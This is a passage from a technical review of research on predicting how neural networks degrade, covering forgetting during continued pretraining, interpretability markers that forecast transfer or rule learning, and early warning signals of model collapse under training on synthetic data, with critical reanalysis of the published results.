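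The researchers checked whether fine-tuning had disrupted the model's attention patterns and found that they had barely changed. They then trained a very small network with no attention to associate keys with values, and it forgot in much the same way. The forgetting therefore most likely occurs because new associations overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. When forgetting is measured also affects the forecast, because measuring only the first few hundred steps would overestimate the eventual damage if replay continued, and measuring only at the end would miss the initial drop.

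*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises research on knowledge circuits, the sets of attention heads and feed-forward layers that together recall a fact. When a model receives new facts in continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of raw text), it first forms a rough circuit whose parts change quickly. After a turning point, the layout settles and training mostly refines the computation within it. The middle and deeper layers learn to extract the new fact before the lower layers enrich their representation of the subject. The research also suggests that models learn facts related to what they already know more efficiently than entirely new ones. If the turning point is reliable, developers could use it to tell when a circuit's layout is stable enough to study, but it would not show which older facts the model had become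 worse at recalling.

### A theory of forgetting

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, derive what continued pretraining should do to old facts in a much simplified one-layer transformer. In their model, the score of a possible answer $o$ is

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s a_s\, y_{o,s},$$

where $a_s$ is the attention to token $s$ of the prompt and $y_{o,s}$ is the support that this token gives the answer. The name "John", for example, may add support for "mathematics" as someone's university subject. Training moves the supports towards values that depend on how often tokens and answers occur together in the current data. If the current data contain only new facts, the model eventually forgets the old ones, whatever its starting point.

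A popular remedy is regularisation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier data. According to Wang and colleagues, this slows forgetting but does not prevent it. Take a single weight that is 0 after the old training and would move to 1 on the new data. With squared errors, a penalty of strength $k$ and an importance of $w$, it settles at

$$\frac{1}{1+kw}.$$

If $kw$ is 1, the weight stops halfway, so regularisation can sometimes protect old knowledge, but the weight still moves to 0.99 if $kw$ is 0.01. In theory, preserving a token's contribution to old facts requires all of its supports to have substantial importance, and Wang and colleagues argue that this won't happen when a model stores many facts. Consistent with this, one standard penalty slowed forgetting in their tests but didn't change where the model ended up.

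Replay changes the outcome itself because the old facts are part of the current data. If a share $\alpha$ of the text is new, the average answer linked to a token becomes $(1-\alpha)$ times the old pattern plus $\alpha$ times the new one. Suppose "John" is linked equally to mathematics and law in the old text, and only to chemistry in the new text. With 10% replay ($\alpha = 0.9$), the pattern becomes 5% mathematics, 5% law and 90% chemistry. The model then has to use the rest of the person's name to determine which field is right.

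Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic biographies of 120,000 people, using 100,000 in the original training and 20,000 in the continued training. For replay, they used text generated by the original model, since developers often can't store or share their old data. This replay trains the model on recycled outputs to prevent decay. The table shows how often Pythia-160M, a model with about 160 million weights, still got the first token of an old fact right. It got about 94% of the new facts right in every case.

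| Source of replayed text | 50% replay | 33% replay | 20% replay | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets of the new text as prompts | 19.0% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 11.0% |
| LAMOL (an earlier method, with special tokens as prompts) | 21.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| STOC (their method, with high-attention snippets as prompts) | 55.9% | 54.9% | 49.8% | 22.0% |
| STOC, with the first six layers frozen | 59.1% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 44.8% |

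These results support the claim that replay content matters, but are less encouraging than the paper's statement that 10% replay preserves a substantial amount of knowledge. Before any continued training, a model of this size that had seen five biographies of each person scored about 95% on new wordings. The drop is also hard to extrapolate. With STOC, reducing replay from 50% to 20% lowered the score by about 6 points, but reducing it from 20% to 10% lowered it by another 28. A developer who had tested only the first three settings would have badly underestimated the drop at the fourth.

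Replaying one stored biography for every person protected knowledge better than replaying two for half the people, even though the amount of text was similar. A forecast therefore has to account for which facts the old data cover, as well as the share of old data.

The same concern applies to more realistic training. The researchers continued training a model with 0.6 billion weights on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, it then scored 22.5% on the MMLU subjects other than law, which is no better than guessing among four options. With STOC, it scored 40.2%. The theory correctly predicts that replay helps, but it doesn't predict how far a given model's score will fall.

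### Learning and forgetting in the same run

A model can also forget facts during pretraining on unaltered data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and other entities each passage mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "the team". This let them compare the facts a model could recall at a checkpoint with the text it had just been trained on. They tested a 1-billion-weight model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. They counted a fact as learned if the model became able to answer a question about it, and as forgotten if it lost that ability.

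The model learned and forgot facts throughout the run. It remembered common facts better overall but also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and it learned 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. Learning was fastest in the last 20,000 steps, even though the training program was by then making its smallest adjustments. Learning peaked in the last interval for countries and in the one before for religions.

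How often a fact appears therefore isn't enough to predict when a model will learn or lose it. Wording may also matter. Among very common facts, those the model got right had appeared more often with both entities named in full. Some of the turnover is probably noise. If two answers are nearly tied, a small change in the weights can swap them, and the test would record a fact as forgotten even though the model had barely changed.

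Those reversals can still be useful. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often each answer switched between right and wrong over six checkpoints. They then gave the final model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked it to complete the original sentence. The model was more likely to accept the false answer when its own answer had switched more often. This supports studying checkpoints, because the final model's correct answers alone would not show which had been unstable. The test changed only the prompt, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuning would destroy the same facts first.

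Research on memorisation also suggests that it matters when a text appears in training. Biderman and colleagues report that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, that memorisation rises sharply at the end, and that models gradually lose earlier material unless it appears again. Their group had predicted that models would memorise later data more. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods found one.

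### Changes that test scores do not show

A network's scores can level off long before its internals do. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) studied grammar in Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-weight model with many public checkpoints. Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, the model's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% (chance) to more than 90%. It then stayed about level until training ended at 286 billion tokens.

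To compare checkpoints, they used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several networks at once. If they had trained a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they could not have directly matched the features. They then measured how much each feature contributed to correct grammar by estimating what would happen if they set it to zero. For checkpoint $c$, a feature's relative importance is

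$$\frac{|\text{effect at } c|}{\text{sum of } |\text{effects}| \text{ at all the checkpoints compared}}.$$

If removing a feature has effects of 0, 0.9 and 4.1 at three checkpoints, its scores are 0, 0.18 and 0.82, so the feature matters mostly at the last checkpoint.

At 1 billion tokens, many important features responded to specific word pieces, such as the "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, the model had features for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. More abstract features kept appearing after accuracy levelled off, including one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, the important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped slightly less at 55 billion tokens than at 6 billion, but much more at 341 billion. Extrapolating from the first two checkpoints would have wrongly predicted that the overlap would keep shrinking.

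These changes might affect how the model handles unusual sentences, but Bayazit and colleagues did not test whether they predict later failures. People also had to interpret the features by reading examples, and the crosscoders covered only one middle layer of each model. The results still show that a stable score is weak evidence that the network has stopped changing.

Hakimi and colleagues found similar changes in the parts of OLMo-7B used for factual recall. They compared 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens with the final model at 2,731 billion. The number of attention heads active in their recall task rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads that served only particular answers changed most. The sets of these heads at the last intermediate checkpoint and in the final model had an overlap of 0.2, where 1 means they are identical. Two sets of 100 heads with 33 in common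 would have about this overlap. But about two thirds of training lay between those checkpoints, so we can't tell from this overlap how quickly the heads changed.

Feed-forward layers appeared much steadier in that study. This is compatible with Zucchet's finding that new facts overwrite old ones in those layers, because a layer can keep helping to recall facts while training changes which facts those are. Hakimi and colleagues classified each feed-forward layer as a single unit, and they warn that this and their high threshold may exaggerate its stability.

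### Where extrapolation breaks down

A loss curve can stay smooth while one skill changes abruptly. Suppose one token in every 1,000 depends on a particular skill, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5.0 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.0045. If the average loss is 2.5, that is 0.18%, less than half the average error of Kang's forecasts, which are among the most accurate in this field. The same arithmetic applies when a model loses a skill. Biderman and colleagues cite work that found such jumps by tracking the loss separately for different kinds of examples. To do this in a forecast, a developer has to decide in advance which kinds to track.

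Some jumps come from the way researchers measure success. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, it gets a whole ten-token answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like an ability that appears suddenly. Kendiukhov notes that other studies found sharp jumps even with continuous measures, so the choice of measure explains only some of them.

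Early results can also rank training runs in the wrong order. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained small transformers on 100 artificial facts inserted into 10 kinds of background text. Each fact appeared in between one and nine of these kinds, depending on the run. They then tested the facts in kinds of text where the model had not seen them. The runs with the most varied text were behind after 3,000 steps but had overtaken the less varied ones by 16,000. For some types of background text, models trained with too little variety never learned to recall facts in unfamiliar settings, although every model eventually scored perfectly in familiar ones.

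Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with real sentence structures. When Pythia-160M was trained on one biography per person, it got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time on the training text, but only 15% of the time on new wordings. With five biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both, so accuracy on the training text did not show how well the model would handle new wordings.

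Models trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn different rules. In "The key to the cabinet is", a model could predict the verb by matching it to the subject or to the nearest noun. Both rules give "is" here, but only the first gives "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are". Biderman and colleagues report that near the point where an ability emerges, runs with different seeds can fall into separate groups that generalise differently and use different internal mechanisms. This is another case of underspecification, so even a correct forecast of the average over many seeds doesn't show which group the released model is in.

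Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though a scaling law would predict a lower loss. This is called catastrophic overtraining. Gottesman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and others that found excessive pretraining can make models resistant to fine-tuning, and that intermediate checkpoints are better starting points for further learning. Biderman and colleagues cite a related result that early checkpoints of the language model RoBERTa worked best for learning to detect hate speech. Zucchet's experiments seem to conflict with this, since the model learned about new people more easily as training went on. But those experiments used small models and simple facts, and measured how easily the model learned, not its overall quality after fine-tuning.

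The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one to fine-tune. It is safer for a developer to fine-tune several checkpoints on the planned data and test the results.

### Which quantities can be forecast

Average loss is the most predictable quantity, as long as the model design and data mix stay the same. The general order of learning is also fairly regular. A language model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. Biderman and colleagues report that such patterns hold across model sizes and designs. Hakimi and colleagues found that OLMo-7B reached 80% accuracy on facts about locations after about 105 billion tokens, but on facts about people's names only after about 290 billion. The model often had the right name among its ten most likely answers well before ranking it first.

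Some abrupt changes can also be predicted if enough similar models have already undergone them. Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer became much better at using earlier text in its prompt at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, formed at the same time. Someone training another model of that kind could reasonably expect the same change at about the same point in training. This kind of prediction isn't possible for an ability that no earlier model has acquired.

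Forgetting is partly predictable. Both Zucchet's experiments and Wang's theory imply that training on new facts without replay seriously damages a model's memory of old ones. The amount of damage depends on the data, the amount of replay and the length of training, so a developer needs trial runs close to the planned one to estimate it. The table above shows that even trial runs at nearby settings can mislead.

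Nobody can yet reliably forecast which facts a model will lose, which passages it will memorise, or which rule a particular seed will produce. Small differences between runs can determine these outcomes while barely affecting the average.

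## The view that summary measurements of representations are enough

Chou and colleagues propose taking a few summary measurements of a trained network and checking how other networks with similar measurements turned out. This is less demanding than trying to trace the network's mechanism to find out which rule it has learned.

A marker is a single number, computed from a network's internals, that is meant to indicate future failure without explaining it, much as cholesterol indicated a risk of heart disease well before biologists had mapped how the body processes fats. Chou and colleagues compute their markers only from in-distribution data, so a forecaster doesn't need examples of the inputs on which the network will fail. They design candidate markers, look for those that correlate with failure in medium-sized experiments, and then try the best ones on models that other people have released.

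The forum post *The limited upside of interpretability* gives a more general reason to prefer summaries. It argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings may be too complex for anyone to derive its behaviour from fine internal detail, but that coarse models of the whole system have a realistic chance of making predictions that hold out-of-distribution. Experiments are needed to test whether coarse models can do this.

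### Each class as a cloud of points

Suppose an image classifier's second-to-last layer produces 512 numbers for each picture. Each picture is then a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the pictures of dogs form a cloud of points. The last layer can only separate the clouds with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to move the clouds apart.

To measure how well they have done this, Chou and colleagues take dimensions away. They project the clouds onto a random subspace, much as a lamp projects the shadow of a solid object onto a wall, and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. A low value means that the clouds are easy to separate. The theory they use gives

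$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\left(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of clouds. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud spreads out. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre's distance from zero. The effective utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has squeezed its clouds without making them easier to separate. All three measurements give extra weight to the points that matter most for placing the boundary, such as dogs that look rather like cats.

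Suppose two clouds have an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9. Then $N_{\text{crit}}$ is $2\times10/(0.9\times2)$, or about 11. Halving the dimension lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$ to about 5.6, and halving the radius instead lowers it to about 4.4.

The participation ratio, an older measurement, shows how a dimension can be a fraction. For a cloud of points with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along its main directions, the ratio is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. A cloud with a variance of 5 in each of two directions has a ratio of 2, and one with variances of 9 and 1 has a ratio of about 1.2, because most of its spread is along one line. The ratio counts every point equally, whether or not the point matters for telling the classes apart.

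### Ten familiar classes and a hundred new ones

In their main experiment, Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each design they varied the learning rate, random seed, optimisation method and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Every network correctly classified more than 99% of its training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images.

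They then froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appears in CIFAR-10. The new layer's accuracy measures how useful the frozen representations are for classes that were not in the network's original training data. The table gives the correlations between that accuracy and two measurements taken on CIFAR-10, as listed on a poster by Chou and colleagues. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

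| Network design | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The poster covers 16 combinations of design, optimisation method and new dataset. The correlation for effective dimension was between 0.62 and 0.95 in every combination, and effective utility did about as well. The correlation for accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from −0.96 to 0.76, so in some settings the networks that did best on the familiar classes did worst on the new ones. Predictive entropy, which other researchers propose as an early warning of model collapse, ranged from −0.75 to 0.85, so it would have been useless to anyone who didn't know the setting.

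These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the markers predict, because the researchers compared 18 measurements and singled out effective dimension and utility after seeing the results. Still, the consistency across designs is hard to explain by chance.

### Why compact clouds transfer badly

In the formula, a lower effective dimension makes clouds easier to separate, yet the networks with the lowest dimension did worst on new classes. Chou and colleagues favour overspecialisation as the explanation, in which a network makes its clouds compact by discarding whatever doesn't help with the classes it was trained on.

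Suppose a network describes each animal with two numbers. The first is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second runs from −1 for plain fur to 1 for striped fur. If the network sets the second number to zero for every animal, the points for cats shrink from a line to a single point, and so do the points for dogs. Cats and dogs are as far apart as before, and the network still tells them apart perfectly. But a new last layer trained later to distinguish striped animals from plain ones will fail, because a striped cat and a plain cat are now the same point.

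The same process could favour shortcuts. A network that recognises cows mainly by the grass around them needs few features, and may fail to recognise one on a beach. Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and low utility as signs that a network relies on a small set of features and uses them inefficiently. They have not shown that these networks used shortcuts, and they say the hypothesis needs a firmer theoretical basis.

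Untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalise badly because they haven't yet learned which differences matter, so a high dimension isn't good in itself. For familiar classes, easier separation is usually a good sign. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (2024) examines networks that learn to handle new examples only long after fitting the training data, and finds that their clouds become much easier to separate at about the time they start to generalise. The rule about dimension therefore applies only among trained networks with similar accuracy.

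The marker also applies only to new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, altered brightness or coarser pixels, the pattern with dimension did not carry over. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a dependable one. This is an important limitation for forecasting degradation, because a deployed classifier often has to recognise the same classes in worse images, and the marker has not been shown to help predict how well it will do so.

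### Choosing between two releases

The more realistic test used trained networks from the official repository of PyTorch, a software library. For 20 architectures, the repository has two sets of weights, v1 and v2, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet, so someone reusing one of these networks for another task would normally choose v2.

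Chou and colleagues predicted that the release with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better, and made no prediction when the differences were within measurement error. They then trained new last layers on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. For one RegNet network, v2 raised ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 80% but lowered effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. As predicted, v2 was worse on cars (40% against 54%) and aircraft (23% against 40%).

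The marker identified the better release in 73% of cases, compared with 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. The 37% is a weak baseline, because a coin toss would be right half the time and choosing the release with lower ImageNet accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. It also appears to cover all 20 architectures, although the marker yielded a prediction for only some of them. The table uses the published results for the 14 pairs with a prediction and compares the marker with choosing v1 every time.

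| Architectures | Pairs | Marker correct | Always choosing v1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet family | 8 | 58 of 72 | 58 of 72 |
| Other convolutional networks | 3 | 22 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| All | 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) | 85 of 126 (67%) |

The marker's whole advantage over always choosing v1 comes from one architecture, WideResNet, where it favoured v2 and was right on eight datasets out of nine. On vision transformers it did slightly worse than chance, and for the largest it was right on one dataset out of nine. The poster adds a fifteenth pair, on which the marker was right five times out of nine.

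The result counts in the marker's favor because nobody could have known beforehand that v1 would usually transfer better, and the usual advice would have been to pick v2. The researchers took the rule from small networks trained on ten classes, and its predictions were in the right direction for much larger networks trained by other people. But 14 pairs, eight of them from one family, are not much evidence that this would happen again.

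Several alternative markers and combinations did about as well as the chosen pair, and some did better, with accuracies ranging from 62% to 76%. Chou and colleagues reply that they wanted only to show that geometry is a better guide than ImageNet accuracy, not to find the single best marker. The disadvantage that the marker detects may also be temporary. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars instead of only the last layer, v1 and v2 ended up at similar levels, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

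### Two rules for the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, a task in which they knew exactly how networks could go wrong. Half the training strings, such as "(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. The other half, such as "(()", were neither equal nor nested, so a network could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking nesting. To find out which each network did, the researchers tested it on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not nested. Only a network that counts would label these true.

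The networks had one to three layers, and the researchers varied the number of attention heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their results on the new ones varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as a network that only counted brackets would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the new strings, but only three of those rejected all of them. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about half of the false ones. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

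The researchers then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in how the networks processed familiar strings. A string breaks the rule at any position where the closing brackets so far, counting from the left, outnumber the opening ones, as at the third bracket of "())(". When the network classified a string, some attention heads consistently gave every violation more attention than any other position, or consistently gave every violation less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

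Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting with nearly even attention.

The researchers tested the sign on networks they had not used to fit it and compared it with two other predictors. One used 15 general statistics about attention that don't refer to nesting. The other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). They scored each predictor by AUC-ROC.

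| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer with records of many similar networks could have predicted a new network's behavior better from its settings than from internal signs. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the internal signs still had some predictive value. The signs also helped distinguish networks trained with the same settings. In every setting with two or three layers that produced mixed results, networks without a hierarchical head tended to score lower than those with one. General statistics predicted as well as the hand-designed sign, which suggests that finding a useful marker doesn't require much insight into the task.

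### An experiment with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models of about 19 million weights each, which turned statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could form the question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

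Here the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that focused on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of the models with such a head, 76% usually applied the main-clause rule to the new sentences, and 85% of the models that usually applied the rule had such a head. Together these give an F1 score of 0.80. But the published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models usually applied the rule, so predicting that every model would do so also gives an F1 of 0.80. The sign classified about 72% of models correctly, against 67% for that constant prediction. It reached an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on held-out models, so it has some predictive value, but this experiment is much weaker support than the one with brackets.

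### Predicting a rule without causing it

To test whether the networks used these heads to apply the rule, the researchers forced all the heads in a bracket network to spread their attention evenly, which removes any pattern. In networks with violation-detecting heads, which always attend to the violations, this change made the network accept more badly nested strings, as one would expect if the heads helped to enforce the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads rejected more of the badly nested strings after the change, so the heads had been making the networks worse at applying the nesting rule, even though they were a sign of it.

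The researchers got this result when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used familiar strings instead, which are all a forecaster would have, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. So the heads that suppress the rule are not quite the same as the heads used for the forecast, although both sets predict it. In the language models, flattening attention in the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

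A part of a network can predict which rule the network follows without supporting that rule, if the same training conditions tend to produce both. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a different response to painkillers without assuming that the hair causes it. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on the new strings.

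By contrast, Huang and colleagues, who developed counterfactual simulation, found that their most robust predictors were features with a causal role. But they predicted which answers of one model would be wrong, while Li's group predicted which of many models had learned a given rule. For Li's purpose, it's enough that the sign and the rule usually occur together. However, a change in training could separate them, and nobody would notice until the forecasts failed.

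Causal tests can also mislead if they use only familiar inputs, because removing a part may do little harm on those inputs but much more on unfamiliar ones. Even removing attention lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### What a reading can be compared with

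An effective dimension of 9.5 means little without a record of the dimensions and later performance of many similar networks. Doctors can interpret a blood pressure reading because they have such a record of readings and later illnesses for many similar patients. The v1 releases of ResNet-152 and the smallest vision transformer have almost the same dimension (9.48 and 9.56), but their features support accuracies of 48% and 80% on cars. So there is no general threshold below which a network is at risk, and a developer can only compare networks of the same design.

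The experiments had many comparable networks. Chou's group trained up to 48 for each combination of design and optimisation method, and Li's trained 270. A company that trains one very large model at a time has only a few predecessors and some smaller versions, which probably differ from it in several ways at once. Even with enough networks to compare, a correlation only ranks them and doesn't give an error rate. If the developer already has labelled examples of the new task, training a new last layer on them shows directly how well the network handles it. The marker is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows yet what the new task will be.

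A new training recipe is the hardest case, because a forecast would be most useful there and old comparisons are least reliable. Chou and colleagues can reply that the marker worked more often than not on the PyTorch networks, which came from varied and partly undisclosed recipes. But the vision transformers are a counterexample, and in Li's experiment the head's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 only because the combination of depth and weight decay was new.

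### The gap to large generative models

Neither group has tested a marker on a large generative model. Chou and colleagues call the extension to language an open challenge, and suggest that researchers first identify the relevant failures and then look for measurements that correlate with them. The extension is a big change because a model that writes essays and code lacks a classifier's fixed list of classes, each with its own cloud.

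Work on such measurements is at an early stage. *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a marker for how well a language model handles new combinations of familiar parts. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model will solve a math or coding problem, using its activations before it starts to answer. The probes did much better than surface features such as question length. But they score individual questions, which helps in deciding how to allocate computation but doesn't show how one model compares with another.

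*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how editing a prompt would change a language model's unexpected behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Access to a large model's internals therefore isn't automatically an advantage over reading its output, though the study didn't test geometric markers.

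Li and colleagues accept that their method may be hard to scale, because individual attention heads matter less in larger models and because, outside artificial tasks, researchers seldom know in advance which rules a model might have learned. They argue that random variation between training runs shrinks with scale but doesn't disappear. They also argue that imperfect predictions would still be useful if they flagged likely failures at the edges of a model's range, as an engineer's tolerances do for an instrument. These warnings would show a developer where to test more, but the developer would still have to run the tests to find out how often the model fails.

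## Whether internal signals warn of decay before outputs do

The markers in the last section are used to compare one network with many others. A developer who trains a series of models, or fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, can instead compare a network with its own earlier versions and look for internal changes that come before any decline in its outputs. Such changes are useful as a warning only if they appear early and rarely occur when nothing is wrong.

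### Five runs on children's stories

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, reports the five runs in which hidden decay came first, by a median of two generations. Zhang uses "silent collapse" to mean a period in which a model deteriorates internally while its perplexity stays level or improves. Zhang trained a small transformer on TinyStories, then trained each later generation on a mixture of real stories and stories generated by the previous model. To track hidden decay, Zhang measured each generation's average predictive entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts, called anchors.

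The median run reached the threshold for hidden decay (half the starting entropy) at generation 4 and the threshold for visible decay (five times the best perplexity) at generation 6. By the end of the runs, perplexity averaged about 190 million.

The warning is less impressive given the schedule for adding synthetic text. The planned synthetic share rose by 25 percentage points per generation and reached 100% at generation 4. In the median run, the warning came just as Zhang removed the last of the real stories, when anyone who knew the schedule had reason to worry without measuring entropy.

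The published quartiles also don't fit the claim that hidden decay came first in all five runs. The quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for hidden decay, and both are generation 6 for visible decay. With five runs, this means that hidden decay came no earlier than visible decay in at least one run.

### The drift statistic

Predictive entropy isn't really an internal signal. Anyone who can see a network's output probabilities can calculate it without examining a single layer. Zhang's second signal, representation drift, does come from inside. Let $z_g$ be the activations of the second-to-last layer at generation $g$, averaged over the anchors. The drift is

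$$S_g = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=0}^{W-1}\frac{\lVert z_{g-k}-z_{g-k-1}\rVert^2}{\lVert z_{g-k-1}\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $W$ is the number of recent steps to average over and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose $W=1$ and there are only two activations. If they move from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the drift is the squared distance, 1, divided by the squared length of the old pair, 25, which is 0.04. If the next generation moves only to (3, 5.5), the drift falls to about 0.007. Zhang treats falling drift as a warning, on the theory that successive models become more alike as variety disappears.

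Drift can also fall in a healthy process. In the earlier example of the drifting mean, the estimate under accumulation moves by $e_t/t$ at generation $t$, so its expected squared step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001 by the tenth generation. Under replacement, the expected squared step stays at 0.01. An alarm for falling drift would therefore go off in the loop whose error stays bounded and miss the one whose expected error keeps growing. That example holds variance fixed, and real networks also lose variety, which could make drift more informative. But falling drift alone can't show whether a model is converging on something good or bad. Zhang used drift to date hidden decay only where entropy was ambiguous, so the two-generation lead is mainly evidence about entropy.

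*SIGMA* (2026) offers another candidate internal signal, a measure based on the spectrum of a model's representations (roughly, how their variation is spread over different directions). When each generation trained on its predecessor's continuations, this measure drifted down from the first generation, before the outputs looked obviously repetitive. The drift starts early enough to serve as a warning, but it doesn't indicate whether or when the outputs will visibly decay.

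### How the threshold sets the lead time

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 (124 million weights) on WikiText-2. One run had no protection against synthetic text, one kept 10% real text in the mixture, and one used a regulator that cut the synthetic share as entropy fell. Each cell gives entropy, then perplexity.

| Generation | No protection | 10% real text | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
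| 0 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07, 25.7 | 2.15, 27.8 | 3.07, 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64, 23.0 | 1.69, 32.9 | 2.80, 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12, 25.2 | 1.71, 34.0 | 2.63, 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25, 50.1 | 1.79, 33.8 | 2.51, 21.5 |
| 5 | 1.05, 74.7 | 1.79, 33.6 | 2.56, 20.9 |
| 7 | 0.87, 130.0 | 1.98, 31.9 | 2.55, 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78, 208.0 | 2.21, 29.7 | 2.46, 21.0 |

The first two generations of the unprotected run are the best evidence for silent collapse. Entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.64 while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0, so a developer watching only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better.

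But perplexity began to rise at generation 3, and entropy did not cross the half mark (1.74) until generation 4. How much warning entropy gives depends on what counts as visible decay. Under Zhang's rule of five times the best perplexity, visible decay begins at generation 7, so entropy leads by three generations, but a developer would be unlikely to wait that long before investigating. At three times the best perplexity the lead is one generation, and at twice the best there is none. If any rise counts, perplexity gives the warning first.

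Making the entropy alarm more sensitive would not have distinguished the run that collapsed from the two that didn't. An alarm set to go off after a 20% fall in entropy would have gone off at generation 2 in the unprotected run, which collapsed, one generation before perplexity changed direction. But it would also have gone off at generation 1 in the run with 10% real text and at generation 3 in the regulated run.

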